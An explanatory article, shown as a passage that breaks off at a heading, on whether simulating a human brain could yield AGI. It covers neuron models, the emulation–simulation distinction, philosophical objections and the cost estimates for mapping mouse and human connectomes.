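# Simulating a brain as a route to artificial general intelligence, and the problem of finding which parts of the brain matter

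## What it means to simulate a brain

Brain simulation is the attempt to reproduce the activity of a nervous system on a computer. Most scientists who work on it want to understand how brains perceive, remember and decide, or to test treatments for brain disease before giving them to patients. Some also see it as a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most of the intellectual tasks a person can. They reason that the human brain produces human intelligence, so a computer that reproduced the brain closely enough should be intelligent too. *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013) describes this as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it".

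People who have studied the idea disagree about how far the reasoning holds. Some expect a faithful copy to work. Others accept the principle but think the job is too large. Some doubt that anyone can separate the parts of the brain that produce intelligence from the rest, and others hold that engineers need the brain's principles but don't have to copy its details. They all rely on the same small body of research in biology and modelling.

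### Neurons and the cells around them

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that do its fast signalling. A neuron collects signals on branches called dendrites and sends its own signal out along a fibre called the axon. Its membrane keeps electrically charged atoms, or ions, at different concentrations on its two sides, so the inside of a resting cell sits at roughly −70 millivolts relative to the outside. Ion channels, proteins set into the membrane, open and close to let particular ions through, which changes the voltage. When incoming signals raise it to about −55 to −50 millivolts, the neuron fires a spike, or action potential, in which the voltage shoots up and falls back in about a millisecond. Naud and Gerstner describe spikes as all-or-nothing events of very uniform shape. If a neuron's spikes all look the same, the information they carry must lie in whether and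 when they occur.

At the end of the axon, the spike reaches a synapse, a junction with another neuron. There it releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which opens channels in the next cell and slightly raises (excitation) or lowers (inhibition) that cell's voltage. A single neuron can make thousands or tens of thousands of these connections, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026). Synapses change with use. Some changes fade within seconds, while others last for hours or days, and most neuroscientists think the lasting ones are the basis of learning and memory. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses.

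A connectome does not show the mix of ion channels in each neuron, and that mix makes every neuron's behaviour in principle unique. In Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung sees one hope of dealing with this variety, because neurons fall into types and measuring some members of a type may tell a modeller about the rest. A connectome also omits neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how neurons respond instead of passing a fast signal from one to the next. It omits glia too, the brain's non-neuronal cells, which support neurons and influence their signalling.

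### Simulation and emulation

In everyday speech, "simulating a brain" covers any computer model of one. Specialists often use "simulation" more narrowly and contrast it with "emulation", a term from computer science. There, emulation means running one machine's programs on another by imitating the first machine's inner workings. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) brought the contrast into discussions of the brain. A simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation does so by reproducing their internal causes at some suitable level of description.

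Their formal version makes the difference exact. Let a system have an internal state x, which a rule f updates at each step from the current state and the input I, and let a second rule g turn the state into an output O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if it produces the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a relabelling of the states. This extra condition rules out a system that works quite differently inside but whose output rule G compensates for the difference.

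If a simulation had to match the original's behavior exactly, no simulation of a brain would qualify. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so two copies that start with tiny differences drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. The simulation would then do something the original might have done, though not always what it did.

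Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, kept the distinction and illustrated it with a thought experiment. An engineer trains a large language model (a program that learns to continue text) on everything one person has written in a diary. The model may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions very well. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Better language models would not remove this difference, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

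The term "brain simulation" is used inconsistently, even by the same writer. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, said in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that language models are "in a sense" brain simulators. In his Asimov Press essay, *Building Brains on a Computer*, he wrote that they are not, because their architecture differs from the brain's.

Simulating a brain at a chosen level works only if the brain's behaviour at that level can be predicted without tracking the finer levels below it. Sandberg and Bostrom call this condition scale separation. Computers meet it. Someone who emulates an old computer copies the contents of its memory and the steps of its processor but ignores the electrons in its circuits, because the machine's logic does not depend on the fine detail of the currents. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole-brain emulation would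 be infeasible if the brain had no such level.

They also distinguish copying a brain from copying a person. A "species generic" emulation would show the full range of human behaviour and the full human capacity to learn. An "individual" emulation would also keep most of one particular brain's memories and skills. Much of the popular interest in the subject, under the name "uploading", concerns the individual kind, but the generic kind would be enough for AGI.

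### Recording, mapping and modelling

In the 2008 scheme, a team would scan a brain, interpret the scan to build a software model, and run it. Zanichelli and colleagues instead divide the work into recording the activity of living brains, mapping their structure, and modelling the result. The change reflects the practical lesson that a scan of dead tissue leaves many of a model's parameters unknown.

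Neural activity has to be recorded while the animal is alive. Some methods use molecules that glow when a neuron is active, so that a microscope can follow many thousands of cells at once, though usually too slowly to detect each spike. Fine electrodes time spikes to the millisecond but record from only hundreds to a few thousand neurons. With optogenetics, experimenters make chosen neurons sensitive to light and then switch them on or off, which shows what the neurons cause as well as what their activity correlates with.

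Technicians map a brain after death by fixing it chemically, cutting it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and photographing each section with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces every neuron from one section to the next, and people then correct its mistakes. The images show the wiring well but show little of the chemistry, such as which neurotransmitter a synapse uses or which ion channels a cell has.

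The modeller gives each neuron an equation and each synapse a strength, using the map to decide which neurons connect and the recordings to adjust the remaining numbers. The modeller can then check the model by comparing its predictions with recordings not used in the fitting, or by having it drive a simulated or robotic body and comparing the body's movements with the animal's. A mismatch suggests missing data or a wrong choice of model.

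### The ladder of detail

The modeller chooses how much detail about each neuron to include in the equations. The main options can be ordered from least to most detailed, and each one includes more biology than the last and usually takes more computation.

| Type of model | What it tracks | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Firing-rate unit | An average number of spikes per second, for a neuron or a group | The timing of single spikes |
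| Point neuron | One voltage and a rule for firing | The cell's shape and the workings of its ion channels |
| Multicompartment neuron | A voltage and a set of ion channels for each segment of the cell | Individual molecules |
| Molecular model | The positions and movements of atoms or molecules | Very little, but over tiny volumes and times |

Sandberg and Bostrom use a finer scale of eleven levels, on which these four correspond roughly to levels 3, 4, 5 and 10. Models at the levels between 5 and 10 add the concentrations of neurotransmitters, then of proteins, then the arrangement of proteins inside the cell. In an informal poll at the workshop that led to the roadmap, most participants guessed that an emulation would need a model between levels 4 and 6.

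The simplest spiking point neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire model. It goes back to the French physiologist Louis Lapicque in 1907, before anyone knew much about how nerve membranes work. The derivation in Neuronal Dynamics' *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, a textbook chapter, starts from two electrical facts about the membrane: it stores charge, as a capacitor does, and it slowly leaks charge, as a resistor does. Any current I that enters the cell must therefore either leak out or change the voltage. Written as an equation, this becomes

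τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + RI

where V is the voltage, V_rest its resting value, R the membrane's resistance and τ (tau) the time constant, which is the resistance multiplied by the capacitance. The first term on the right pulls the voltage back towards rest, and the second pushes it away. With no input, a disturbance shrinks to about 37 per cent of its size in one time constant. The equation produces no spikes, so the model adds a rule: when V reaches a fixed threshold, the program records a spike and resets V to a lower value.

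For example, suppose a neuron has a time constant of 20 milliseconds, a threshold 15 millivolts above rest, and a steady input that would settle its voltage 20 millivolts above rest if it never spiked. After each spike, the voltage returns to rest. Starting from rest, the voltage after t milliseconds is 20 × (1 − e^(−t/20)) millivolts above rest. It reaches the threshold when e^(−t/20) equals one quarter, at t = 20 × ln 4, or about 27.7 milliseconds. The neuron then spikes, resets and repeats the climb, so it fires about 36 times a second.

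Small changes to the input can have large effects. An input that would settle at 14 millivolts never reaches the threshold, so the neuron never fires. Doubling the original input cuts the interval between spikes to 9.4 milliseconds and nearly triples the rate, from 36 to about 106 spikes a second. Heeger (2000), in *Integrate and Fire Model of Spike Generation*, adds a dead time after each spike, 4 milliseconds in his example, which would lower the original rate to about 32 spikes a second.

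In a simulated network, each spike adds a pulse to the input of every neuron it reaches. The pulse is positive for excitatory synapses and negative for inhibitory ones, and is scaled by the strength of the synapse. The computer advances the simulation in small time steps. At each step, it updates every neuron's voltage, identifies which neurons have crossed their thresholds, and delivers their pulses. The programmer can follow this procedure without knowing what the network is for.

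Given a steady input, the basic model fires at regular intervals, while neurons in the living cortex fire very irregularly. Heeger notes that adding plenty of noisy input only partly fixes this. The model also cannot produce bursts of spikes. A variant by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich adds a second variable that tracks recovery after a spike. With four adjustable numbers, it reproduces bursts and many other firing patterns, though it still doesn't represent ion channels explicitly.

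The equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, after experiments on the giant axon of the squid, include ion channels. The flows of sodium and potassium each depend on gates that open and close with the voltage, and the equations produce the spike and its shape without a separate rule for spiking. A multicompartment model divides the neuron into segments, usually with equations of this kind in each, and lets current pass between neighbouring segments. One branch of a dendrite can then produce its own local spike, or respond only when two inputs arrive together, which is impossible in a model that leaves out the neuron's shape. Some models use thousands of segments, but Zanichelli and colleagues report the view that two to five are often enough.

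Molecular models are the most detailed models that are practical to run. They usually simulate picoseconds to nanoseconds of activity, or a few microseconds on the best hardware, whereas ion channels can take milliseconds or longer to open and close. Zanichelli and colleagues expect molecular models to supply numbers for coarser models, but don't expect anyone to simulate a whole brain with them. They treat how coarse a model can be without losing what matters as an open empirical question.

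### From Blue Brain to the 2025 report

Large projects to simulate a mammal's brain began in 2005 with the Blue Brain Project, which set out to build a digital rodent brain. Two years later, the Future of Humanity Institute held a workshop in Oxford for neuroscientists, computing experts and others, and Sandberg and Bostrom turned its discussions into the 2008 roadmap. The European Union's Human Brain Project pursued goals related to Blue Brain's from 2013 to 2023, with roughly €1 billion in funding. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons (2025) concludes that Blue Brain produced useful tools and data, but that several of its original goals proved harder to reach than expected. Blue Brain's published models cover less than a tenth of the rat brain. In 2025, Zanichelli, Schons and three colleagues reviewed what had changed since the roadmap in five species: the worm *C. elegans*, the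 larval zebrafish, the fruit fly, the mouse and the human. They estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

### What counts as a minimal brain emulation

The website edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) also defines a "minimal brain emulation". It must include approximately all of the brain's neurons, follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses, represent the diversity of cell types, use at least point neurons, and run on the timescale of spikes. The definition does not require neuromodulators or learning.

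The report's two versions define "whole brain" differently. The full-length text requires 90 per cent of the neurons, while the website edition requires 95 per cent of the neurons across 95 per cent of the brain's volume. A fruit-fly model published in 2024 contains, by Schons's account, over 127,000 neurons. The website edition puts the fly's total at about 140,000, so the model would have roughly 91 per cent of the neurons and meet only the full-length text's definition. "Whole brain" below follows that definition.

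A model can have as many neurons as a human brain and still not meet the criteria above. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one with 86 billion spiking point neurons, whose builders estimated the connections from scans that divide the brain into three-millimetre cubes. It does not meet the criteria because nobody has a synapse-level connectome of a human brain to base it on.

A model that passes is not necessarily a good copy. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, the degree to which a model's predictions match measurements from the biological brain. A model could have every neuron and connection in place but the wrong synaptic strengths, and then it would not behave like any animal. Schons proposes a stricter standard, "biologically faithful" emulation, which adds multicompartment neurons, non-neuronal cells, interacting neuromodulators, the growth and pruning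 of connections, and a virtual body. Despite its name, this standard is also a list of components, and a model that had them all would still need to be tested against a living brain.

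## The case that a faithful copy of a brain would be generally intelligent

Sandberg and Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers all expect a sufficiently faithful copy of a human brain to be as capable as the original. Their arguments differ in wording but share an outline:

1. Human brains produce general intelligence.
2. A brain is a physical system, whose parts interact according to laws.
3. A computer can calculate the relevant physical processes accurately enough.
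4. Therefore a program that reproduces those processes, with a suitable body and environment, would have the brain's intellectual capacities.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, comes closest to this form. His premises are that the human brain is a machine, that people will one day be able to emulate it, and that doing so will produce AI of at least human level. By "machine" he means a complex system of law-governed parts, which every other organ appears to be. He supports the second premise by claiming that a computer can simulate microscopic physics to any desired accuracy, and that simulating a machine's microscopic physics closely enough emulates the machine. The third premise is close to true by definition, because he counts a program as an emulation only if it reproduces the brain's approximate patterns of behaviour, and he measures intelligence by behaviour. The argument does not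 extend beyond human level, because making a copy more accurate does not make it more intelligent than the original.

Sandberg and Bostrom assume that a computer could in principle calculate the brain's activity, or that any part it could not calculate makes no difference to behaviour. They treat physicalism, the view that everything depends on the physical, as convenient but not strictly necessary. They would also need multiple realizability, the thesis that the same mental state can occur in physically different systems, to claim that the copy would be conscious. They do not need it to claim that a copy could do a human job, so the case for AGI assumes less than the case for uploading a conscious person.

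Simulating the body as well as the brain would add work but probably not much computation. The spinal cord has about 13.5 million neurons, a tiny fraction of the brain's total, but it stores some of what a person has learned about controlling movement. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a copied brain could adapt to a generic spinal cord, though its simulated body might be almost paralysed for what would feel like months. The model would also need some of the body's chemistry, such as hormones and dissolved gases, most of which changes more slowly than neural activity.

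### Copying without understanding

Sandberg and Bostrom see a great advantage in copying a brain, because nobody would first have to work out how intelligence arises. They distinguish knowing why a piece of cortex is organised as it is from knowing how it is organised and how it responds to signals. A copy requires only the second kind of knowledge, which consists of a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. Suppose that people form concepts with the help of synchronised oscillations across many neurons. If the oscillations arise from the properties of the neurons and their connections, a program that gets those properties right will oscillate too, even if its programmers don't know that oscillations play a role in forming concepts. Sandberg and Bostrom use the term "non-organicism" for the assumption that it is enough to know the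 parts and how they interact, without understanding the brain as a whole.

Engineers would still need some understanding of the brain to copy it. A modeller needs theories of neurons to decide what to measure, and needs to know enough about behaviour to tell whether the copy is working. A more detailed model requires less new understanding but more computing power. The rules that govern molecules are well known, but simulating a brain at that level would take an enormous amount of computation. A model built from whole brain regions would run easily, but someone would first have to discover what each region computes.

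This argument requires a level of detail below which the brain's parts can be left out of the simulation. Chalmers's argument from microscopic physics does not, since a program that tracked every particle would leave nothing out. Sandberg and Bostrom agree that such a program would plausibly work, but molecular models are far too slow to be a practical way to build AGI. A usable version of the argument therefore needs scale separation at some level well above the atom, and the third premise assumes this separation by using the word "relevant".

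Only some physical systems can be predicted at a large scale without simulating the small scale. In a laser, a physicist can accurately predict how the beam's modes grow and decay without following the atoms as they interact with the oscillating electromagnetic field. Sandberg and Bostrom say that this is impossible for turbulence in a fluid. They suggest that in the brain, the cut-off below which detail can be ignored might lie at the synapse, with a simple rule for its strength replacing its detailed chemistry. It might also lie lower, between single molecules and their concentrations, or, less probably, higher, at columns of cortical neurons. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Kent (2019) states the assumption more generally, as the hypothesis that finitely many features and processes of the brain are enough to describe all of human behaviour. He considers this hypothesis unestablished.

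A computer has such a level because engineers designed it to have one. A blog post in The New Atlantis gives the example of two machines that store symbols on tape, one magnetically and the other as painted colours. Both tapes have a colour and a magnetic state, so which property an emulator can ignore depends on how the designer chose to represent symbols, and nobody has a design document for the brain.

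In *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, Muehlhauser (2014) asked the neuroscientist Randal Koene about each assumption in the 2008 roadmap. Koene, who had proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, answered "yes-ish" on scale separation. He expects a copy to work mostly at one level but to need a deeper level in places, for instance where different receptors affect how particular neurons communicate. He also thinks that bursts of spikes and overlap in what neurons do make the brain more predictable, so that one region can rely on the signals of another. If he is right, much of the molecular detail probably averages out, but a modeller would still have to find out which details are safe to omit.

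### Replacing neurons one at a time

A well-known thought experiment turns a living brain into a copy step by step. The philosopher Zenon Pylyshyn described a version in 1980, and Chalmers has used it since the 1990s. In *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014), a tiny device attaches itself to one neuron, learns to simulate it, and takes its place once the simulation is good enough. The device may keep the cell's own receptors and outputs and leave only the processing between them to a computer, connected by radio. The neighbouring cells receive the same signals as before, so they and the person behave as before. Devices then replace the remaining neurons one by one. If no replacement changes the person's behaviour, the artificial brain at the end can do everything the person could.

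Chalmers uses the story mainly to argue that the artificial brain would be conscious. If it were not, consciousness must have vanished either suddenly or gradually. A sudden loss would mean that one tiny component made the difference between a rich experience and none. If the loss were gradual, some people would sincerely insist that nothing had changed when little of their experience remained. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe and concludes that consciousness would survive.

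Someone interested only in intelligence can leave that argument aside, because Chalmers assumes from the start that the behaviour is preserved. He stipulates that each artificial part perfectly duplicates the inputs and outputs of the original, including glia and parts smaller than neurons "to the extent that these are relevant". He acknowledges that no program could replace a neuron whose responses were not computable.

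Specifying a neuron's inputs and outputs is difficult. If only spikes count, the device has to turn incoming spikes into outgoing ones at the right times. But a living neuron also responds to neuromodulators, exchanges signals with glia, changes the strength of its synapses, and grows and retracts branches over months. A device that handled only spikes might pass a test lasting one second and fail one lasting a year. Koene compares the problem to studying an unknown component on a computer chip. An engineer records whether the component's voltages are above or below a threshold and ignores its heat, because the engineer already knows which signals matter. Researchers still have to find out which signals matter for a neuron, and the philosopher Rosa Cao has attacked the thought experiment for this reason.

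The thought experiment also requires each device to replace its neuron perfectly, because an error that might go unnoticed in one device could have a noticeable effect when repeated across 86 billion. It shows that the material of a neuron makes no difference to behaviour if a substitute does everything the neuron does for the rest of the brain. It doesn't show whether engineers could make such a substitute, which again depends on scale separation.

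### Physics that no computer can calculate

The third premise would be false if human thought depended on physical processes that no computer can calculate. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have both argued that no computer can match the human mind. They start from the logician Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They think human mathematicians can see the truth of statements that a machine following such rules could never prove. Penrose attributes this ability to quantum processes in the brain that follow no algorithm.

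Chalmers replies that, even if Penrose is right, the brain is still a mechanical system, and engineers might build an artificial one that uses the same quantum processes. This reply keeps AGI possible but gives up the plan of running a brain on an ordinary computer. Sandberg and Bostrom defend that plan more directly, writing in 2008 that nobody had found evidence of quantum effects in the brain beyond ordinary chemistry. Estimates they cite suggest that the delicate quantum states would break down within 10⁻¹³ seconds, about ten orders of magnitude too fast to affect neurons. Supporters of the quantum view answer that some mechanism in the cell may protect these states. If so, an ordinary computer might be unable to emulate the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that this would be the case if each of the brain's roughly 10¹⁶ microtubules (tiny tubes inside cells) held one quantum bit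 and all of them worked together.

Brains vary continuously while computers work in discrete steps, and this is a more common source of doubt. However, a computer can make its steps as small as necessary, and noise in the brain limits how small they need to be. With 16 binary digits, for example, a program can divide a range of 100 millivolts into 65,536 steps of about 1.5 microvolts each. Electrical recordings from brain tissue commonly have tens of microvolts of background noise, which would hide a difference of one step. A brain could perform calculations beyond any computer only if it used continuous quantities with unlimited precision, which noisy cells are unlikely to achieve.

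Chalmers thinks the most important remaining objection comes from a strong form of dualism, in which a non-physical mind influences the brain. He sees little evidence for this and adds that engineers might be able to emulate even a non-physical influence, but he does not consider the question entirely settled.

### Chaos and noise

The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis rejects whole-brain emulation because, he argues, the most important features of consciousness come from "unpredictable, nonlinear interactions among billions of cells". Koene replied that Nicolelis had given no evidence that it matters whether the interacting components are cells or parts of an emulation. An unpredictable system can also be computable. A program can calculate each step of a chaotic system, even though it cannot forecast a particular real one for long.

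For AGI, a simulation only has to meet Sandberg and Bostrom's weaker standard of doing something the brain might have done, rather than predict exactly what it would do. If a person had slept badly or heard a door slam, they would have had different thoughts that afternoon but been just as intelligent. Similarly, experiments in which stimulating a single neuron influences a sensory decision show that small causes can change what a brain does next, but the brain can still make decisions. If the brain depends on randomness to work, as it may where only a few molecules are involved, a programmer can add random numbers to the simulation.

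This reply covers only errors that behave like noise, and some errors do not. Noise raises a neuron's voltage about as often as it lowers it, whereas a modelling mistake can push in the same direction every time. If every excitatory synapse in a copy were one per cent too strong, the error at each synapse might be much smaller than the noise there, but the whole network could still become overactive. The post in The New Atlantis makes the general point that small approximations may cancel out at the level of the mind or add up to wildly different behaviour, and that nobody knows in advance which will happen. The fact that neurons are noisy therefore does not show that a modeller can safely leave out their details.

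### Why a simulated storm wets nothing

The philosopher John Searle objects that a simulated brain would not understand or experience anything, just as a computer simulation of a storm does not make anyone wet.

Chalmers answers that some properties depend on what a system is made of and others on how its parts are organised. A simulated rainstorm isn't wet because wetness depends on the material, but a simulated computer is a real computer because being a computer depends on organisation. It does real arithmetic, and a user can use its answers. Chalmers argues that consciousness also depends on organisation, based on the neuron-replacement argument, but a biological theorist of consciousness would say that it depends on the material, as wetness does.

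If a simulated mathematician prints a valid proof, the proof is valid whether or not the program experienced anything while writing it. Chalmers therefore measures intelligence by a system's physical outputs, which lets him set aside Searle's objection for the purposes of his argument. The same measure suits AGI, defined as the ability to do intellectual tasks. Searle could still be right that the program understands nothing, and Kent notes that a copy with all of a person's behaviour need not be conscious unless functional organisation is enough for consciousness.

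### Mandelbaum's case against optimism

Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and more*, grants much of the in-principle case and asks whether it justifies optimism. He traces the optimism to computationalism, the view that mental processes are computations over mental representations, which makes copying a mind look possible in principle, and to connectomics, the well-funded effort to map the brain's neural connections, which makes it look feasible in practice. He concludes that brain emulation is no more compelling than the other far-flung routes to superhuman AI.

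Mandelbaum assumes for the sake of argument that mental events are physical and computable. Even then, a connectome would be enough to reproduce a mind only if a mental state is defined by the role it plays and quite different materials can play that role. He finds this view reasonable for beliefs, because a state that perception never caused and that never affected reasoning or action would hardly count as a belief. He finds it less reasonable for motivation and for experiences such as seeing green.

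Mandelbaum considers three theories of what makes an experience conscious. According to the higher-order thought theory, a state is conscious when the person having it also has a thought about it. According to the global workspace theory, it is conscious when many other processes, such as speech and reasoning, can use it. A program could meet either condition. The biological theory, which he associates with the philosopher Ned Block, instead ties consciousness to the brain's own electrical and chemical machinery. Block relies partly on an experiment in which people briefly see twelve letters in three rows. They can report three or four letters from whichever row the experimenter points to afterwards, but only three or four in all if the experimenter points to none. Block infers that people experience more than they can report, which is a problem for the global workspace theory. Mandelbaum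 claims only that nobody has ruled out the biological theory.

Mandelbaum also presents evidence that wiring alone does not determine how a nervous system behaves. In the worm *C. elegans*, neuromodulators affect every neuron and synapse in the connectome. In nervous systems generally, they can silence an entire circuit or switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts. Drugs can cause sleep or hallucinations, probably without altering the connectome. He concludes that his opponents must accept either the biological theory or what he calls subneural functionalism, in which functional roles still define the mind but parts smaller than neurons play them. The biological theory would rule out a conscious copy on the wrong hardware. Under subneural functionalism, a copy would need more information, perhaps enough to duplicate the brain molecule by molecule, and he thinks accepting it would also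 mean giving up non-organicism.

Finally, he argues that consciousness matters even if the goal is only intelligence. Desire seems to involve feeling a certain way, so a copy without feelings might have no motives and do nothing of its own accord. On some theories, it would have no beliefs either, because a belief is partly defined by how it combines with desires to cause action.

The evidence about neuromodulators shows that a connectome is not enough, and Sandberg and Bostrom did not think it was. They described neuromodulation as "probably crucial" and thought it very likely that a copy would need even the neuromodulators that nobody had yet discovered.

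The choice Mandelbaum offers is also less damaging than he suggests. Non-organicism requires knowledge of the parts and how they interact, at whatever level the parts lie. A lower level means more parts to measure and compute, but it doesn't require anyone to understand cognition, and Sandberg and Bostrom expect lower levels to require less understanding. Dopamine is important, but a model could record its concentration in each small volume of tissue instead of tracking every molecule, provided that the brain's behaviour depends on the concentration and not on the position of each molecule.

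Mandelbaum's argument about motivation conflates two kinds of copy. A model built from wiring alone might well be listless, because it would lack the chemical systems that regulate mood and drive. A copy that reproduced the effects of those systems would send its body the same kinds of commands as the original brain, and would get up and start work whether or not it felt anything. Mandelbaum assumes that the brain's events are physical and computable, so whether the copy's inner states counted as real desires would not affect what it did.

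These replies do not answer his criticism of the two sources of optimism. Computationalism implies at most that some program would reproduce a mind, and does not establish how much biology the program must include. Connectomics supplies the wiring, which is not enough on its own. Adding the chemistry may be harder than the 2008 roadmap's summary suggests. In the summary, Sandberg and Bostrom rate undiscovered neuromodulators as a "minor" problem to implement, because a modeller could treat them like the known ones. Elsewhere in the report, they call building quantitative models of neuromodulation "a sizeable challenge for experimental and computational neuroscience".

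## The case that copying a human brain is possible in principle but impractical

Someone can accept every premise of the argument that a brain can be copied faithfully and still doubt that anyone will ever do it. Schons, who led the 2025 report on brain emulation, once had this doubt but has since changed his mind. He recalls in Asimov Press that when he first heard people seriously discuss running a brain on a computer in 2023, he found the idea absurd because mapping even a mouse brain looked so expensive.

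A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, and copying one would require a map of its wiring, recordings of its activity and a computer big enough to run the finished model. If any one of these costs more than any government will pay, or takes centuries to produce, nobody will reach AGI this way, even if the physics allows it. This judgement can go out of date as prices fall, but it lasts longer where the obstacle is physical.

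### Mapping the wiring

The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, worked out in 2023 what a synapse-level map of a whole mouse brain would take. According to Schons, 20 electron microscopes would have to run continuously for about five years, and their images would fill about 500 petabytes (500 million gigabytes). The imaging would cost $200–300 million. Proofreading, in which people correct the software's tracing, would cost another $7–21 billion. The whole project might take 17 years.

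Proofreading costs so much because a neuron's branches can be thinner than a tenth of a micrometre and run for many millimetres. If the software wrongly breaks a branch, every synapse beyond the break is assigned to the wrong neuron or to none. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* puts the labour at about 100,000 person-years, or $70,000–210,000 per person-year. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit developing a way to automate the work, claims that proofreading makes up more than 95 per cent of the total cost. That is true only near the top of the range. At the bottom, the share is about 86 per cent after adding the $800 million that E11 Bio allows for aligning the images and tracing the neurons.

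*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) gives the volume of a mouse brain as about 500 cubic millimetres and that of a human brain as about 1.2 million, a ratio of 2,400. Imaging a mouse brain with twenty microscopes over five years takes 100 microscope-years, so a human brain would take about 240,000, or 240 years with a thousand microscopes. If the software made mistakes at the same rate as in a mouse brain, correcting them would take 240 million person-years and cost $17–50 trillion, the top of which is close to half the world's annual economic output. Scaling by the number of neurons instead of by volume would halve these figures, but the project would still be impractical.

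Microscopes are getting faster. The table gives estimates by Collins and colleagues for imaging alone. The first two rows describe instruments that have each imaged about a cubic millimetre of brain, the third uses a projected speed, and the fourth combines techniques that nobody has yet used together.

| Method | Price of one microscope | Mouse brain, one microscope | Human brain, one microscope | Human brain, $100 million of microscopes |
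|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified electron microscope (2020) | $250,000 | 1,500 years | 3.6 million years | 9,000 years |
| Electron microscope with 61 beams (2024) | $4 million | 438 years | 1.05 million years | 42,000 years |
| Electron microscope with a steerable beam (2024) | $500,000 | 140 years | 333,000 years | 1,667 years |
| Light microscope with tissue swollen 4.5-fold | $300,000 | 4.7 years | 11,400 years | 34 years |

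The images also need storage, and the amount depends on how finely the microscope divides the tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues assume cubes 10 nanometres across, which gives about an exabyte (a thousand petabytes) for a mouse and 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes) for a human. Collins and colleagues assume cubes 18 nanometres across, about the coarsest they expect software to be able to trace, and estimate 86 petabytes for a mouse and 206 exabytes for a human. Each of the larger cubes has nearly six times the volume of a smaller one, so cube size alone accounts for a nearly sixfold difference. At the 2023 hard disk price of about $11 per terabyte, disks to store the images of a human brain would cost between $2.3 billion and $31 billion.

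When Google Research announced its project to map part of a mouse brain, it considered a zettabyte of data beyond existing technology. Compression may solve much of the problem. Zanichelli and colleagues cite methods that shrink such images by a factor of up to 128, which would reduce 2.8 zettabytes to about 22 exabytes, or roughly $240 million of disks. Storage therefore looks like the easiest mapping cost to reduce.

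The largest piece of human brain imaged so far at synaptic resolution is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole brain. Software found about 16,000 cells in it, and people had fully proofread 104 of the neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote.

### Swollen tissue and automatic tracing

The optimists' best hope for a cheaper map is expansion microscopy. Light microscopes work much faster than electron microscopes, but they normally blur together anything closer than about 200 nanometres, which is far too coarse for tracing fine branches. In expansion microscopy, a technician soaks the tissue in a gel and adds water. The gel swells and pulls the tissue apart evenly, so a light microscope can distinguish structures that were too close together before. But if the tissue swells 4.5 times in each direction, the microscope has to cover 91 times the volume.

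The scheme in the last row of the table uses a microscope that images one layer of gel, dissolves it with ultraviolet light and moves on to the next. Collins and colleagues estimate that 333 such microscopes could image a mouse brain in about five days. But the technique's developers demonstrated it on one part of a mouse brain, the olfactory bulb, at only twofold expansion, which was enough to trace axons but not some of the dendrites and synapses. Collins and colleagues based their estimate on 4.5-fold expansion and assumed that the larger images would be good enough. They also point out that nobody has a reliable way to cut a large brain into blocks before or after expanding it. At 24-fold expansion, which another group has achieved on small samples, a human brain would be more than 3.5 metres long.

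Faster imaging would not help much if people still had to correct the tracing by hand. To reduce this work, E11 Bio makes neurons produce different combinations of marker proteins, which antibodies then stain in different colours. Two fragments with matching colours probably belong to the same neuron, so software can join them even across a gap. Google has also released PATHFINDER, an AI tool that, according to Schons, can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. At that rate, a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours and a human brain about 18 billion. Many computers can share the work, so the cost will depend mostly on how much checking people still have to do.

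Schons argues that these three advances make it possible to map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, or about $1.40 for each of its 70 million neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recent work on larval zebrafish cost roughly $100 a neuron, so the price would have to fall about 70-fold, and mouse neurons are larger and harder to trace. Even if a mouse map did cost only $100 million, a human map would cost about $240 billion, assuming the cost grows in proportion to brain volume. That is far less than $17–50 trillion, and a group of rich countries could pay it, though they seem unlikely to do so just for a wiring diagram.

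Collins and colleagues are more cautious. They think electron microscopes are unlikely to map a human brain for a very long time. They think expansion microscopy might do it in 25 to 50 years, but call that estimate highly uncertain. Koene, one of the group, supports brain emulation, so their caution does not come from hostility to the idea.

### Recording a living brain

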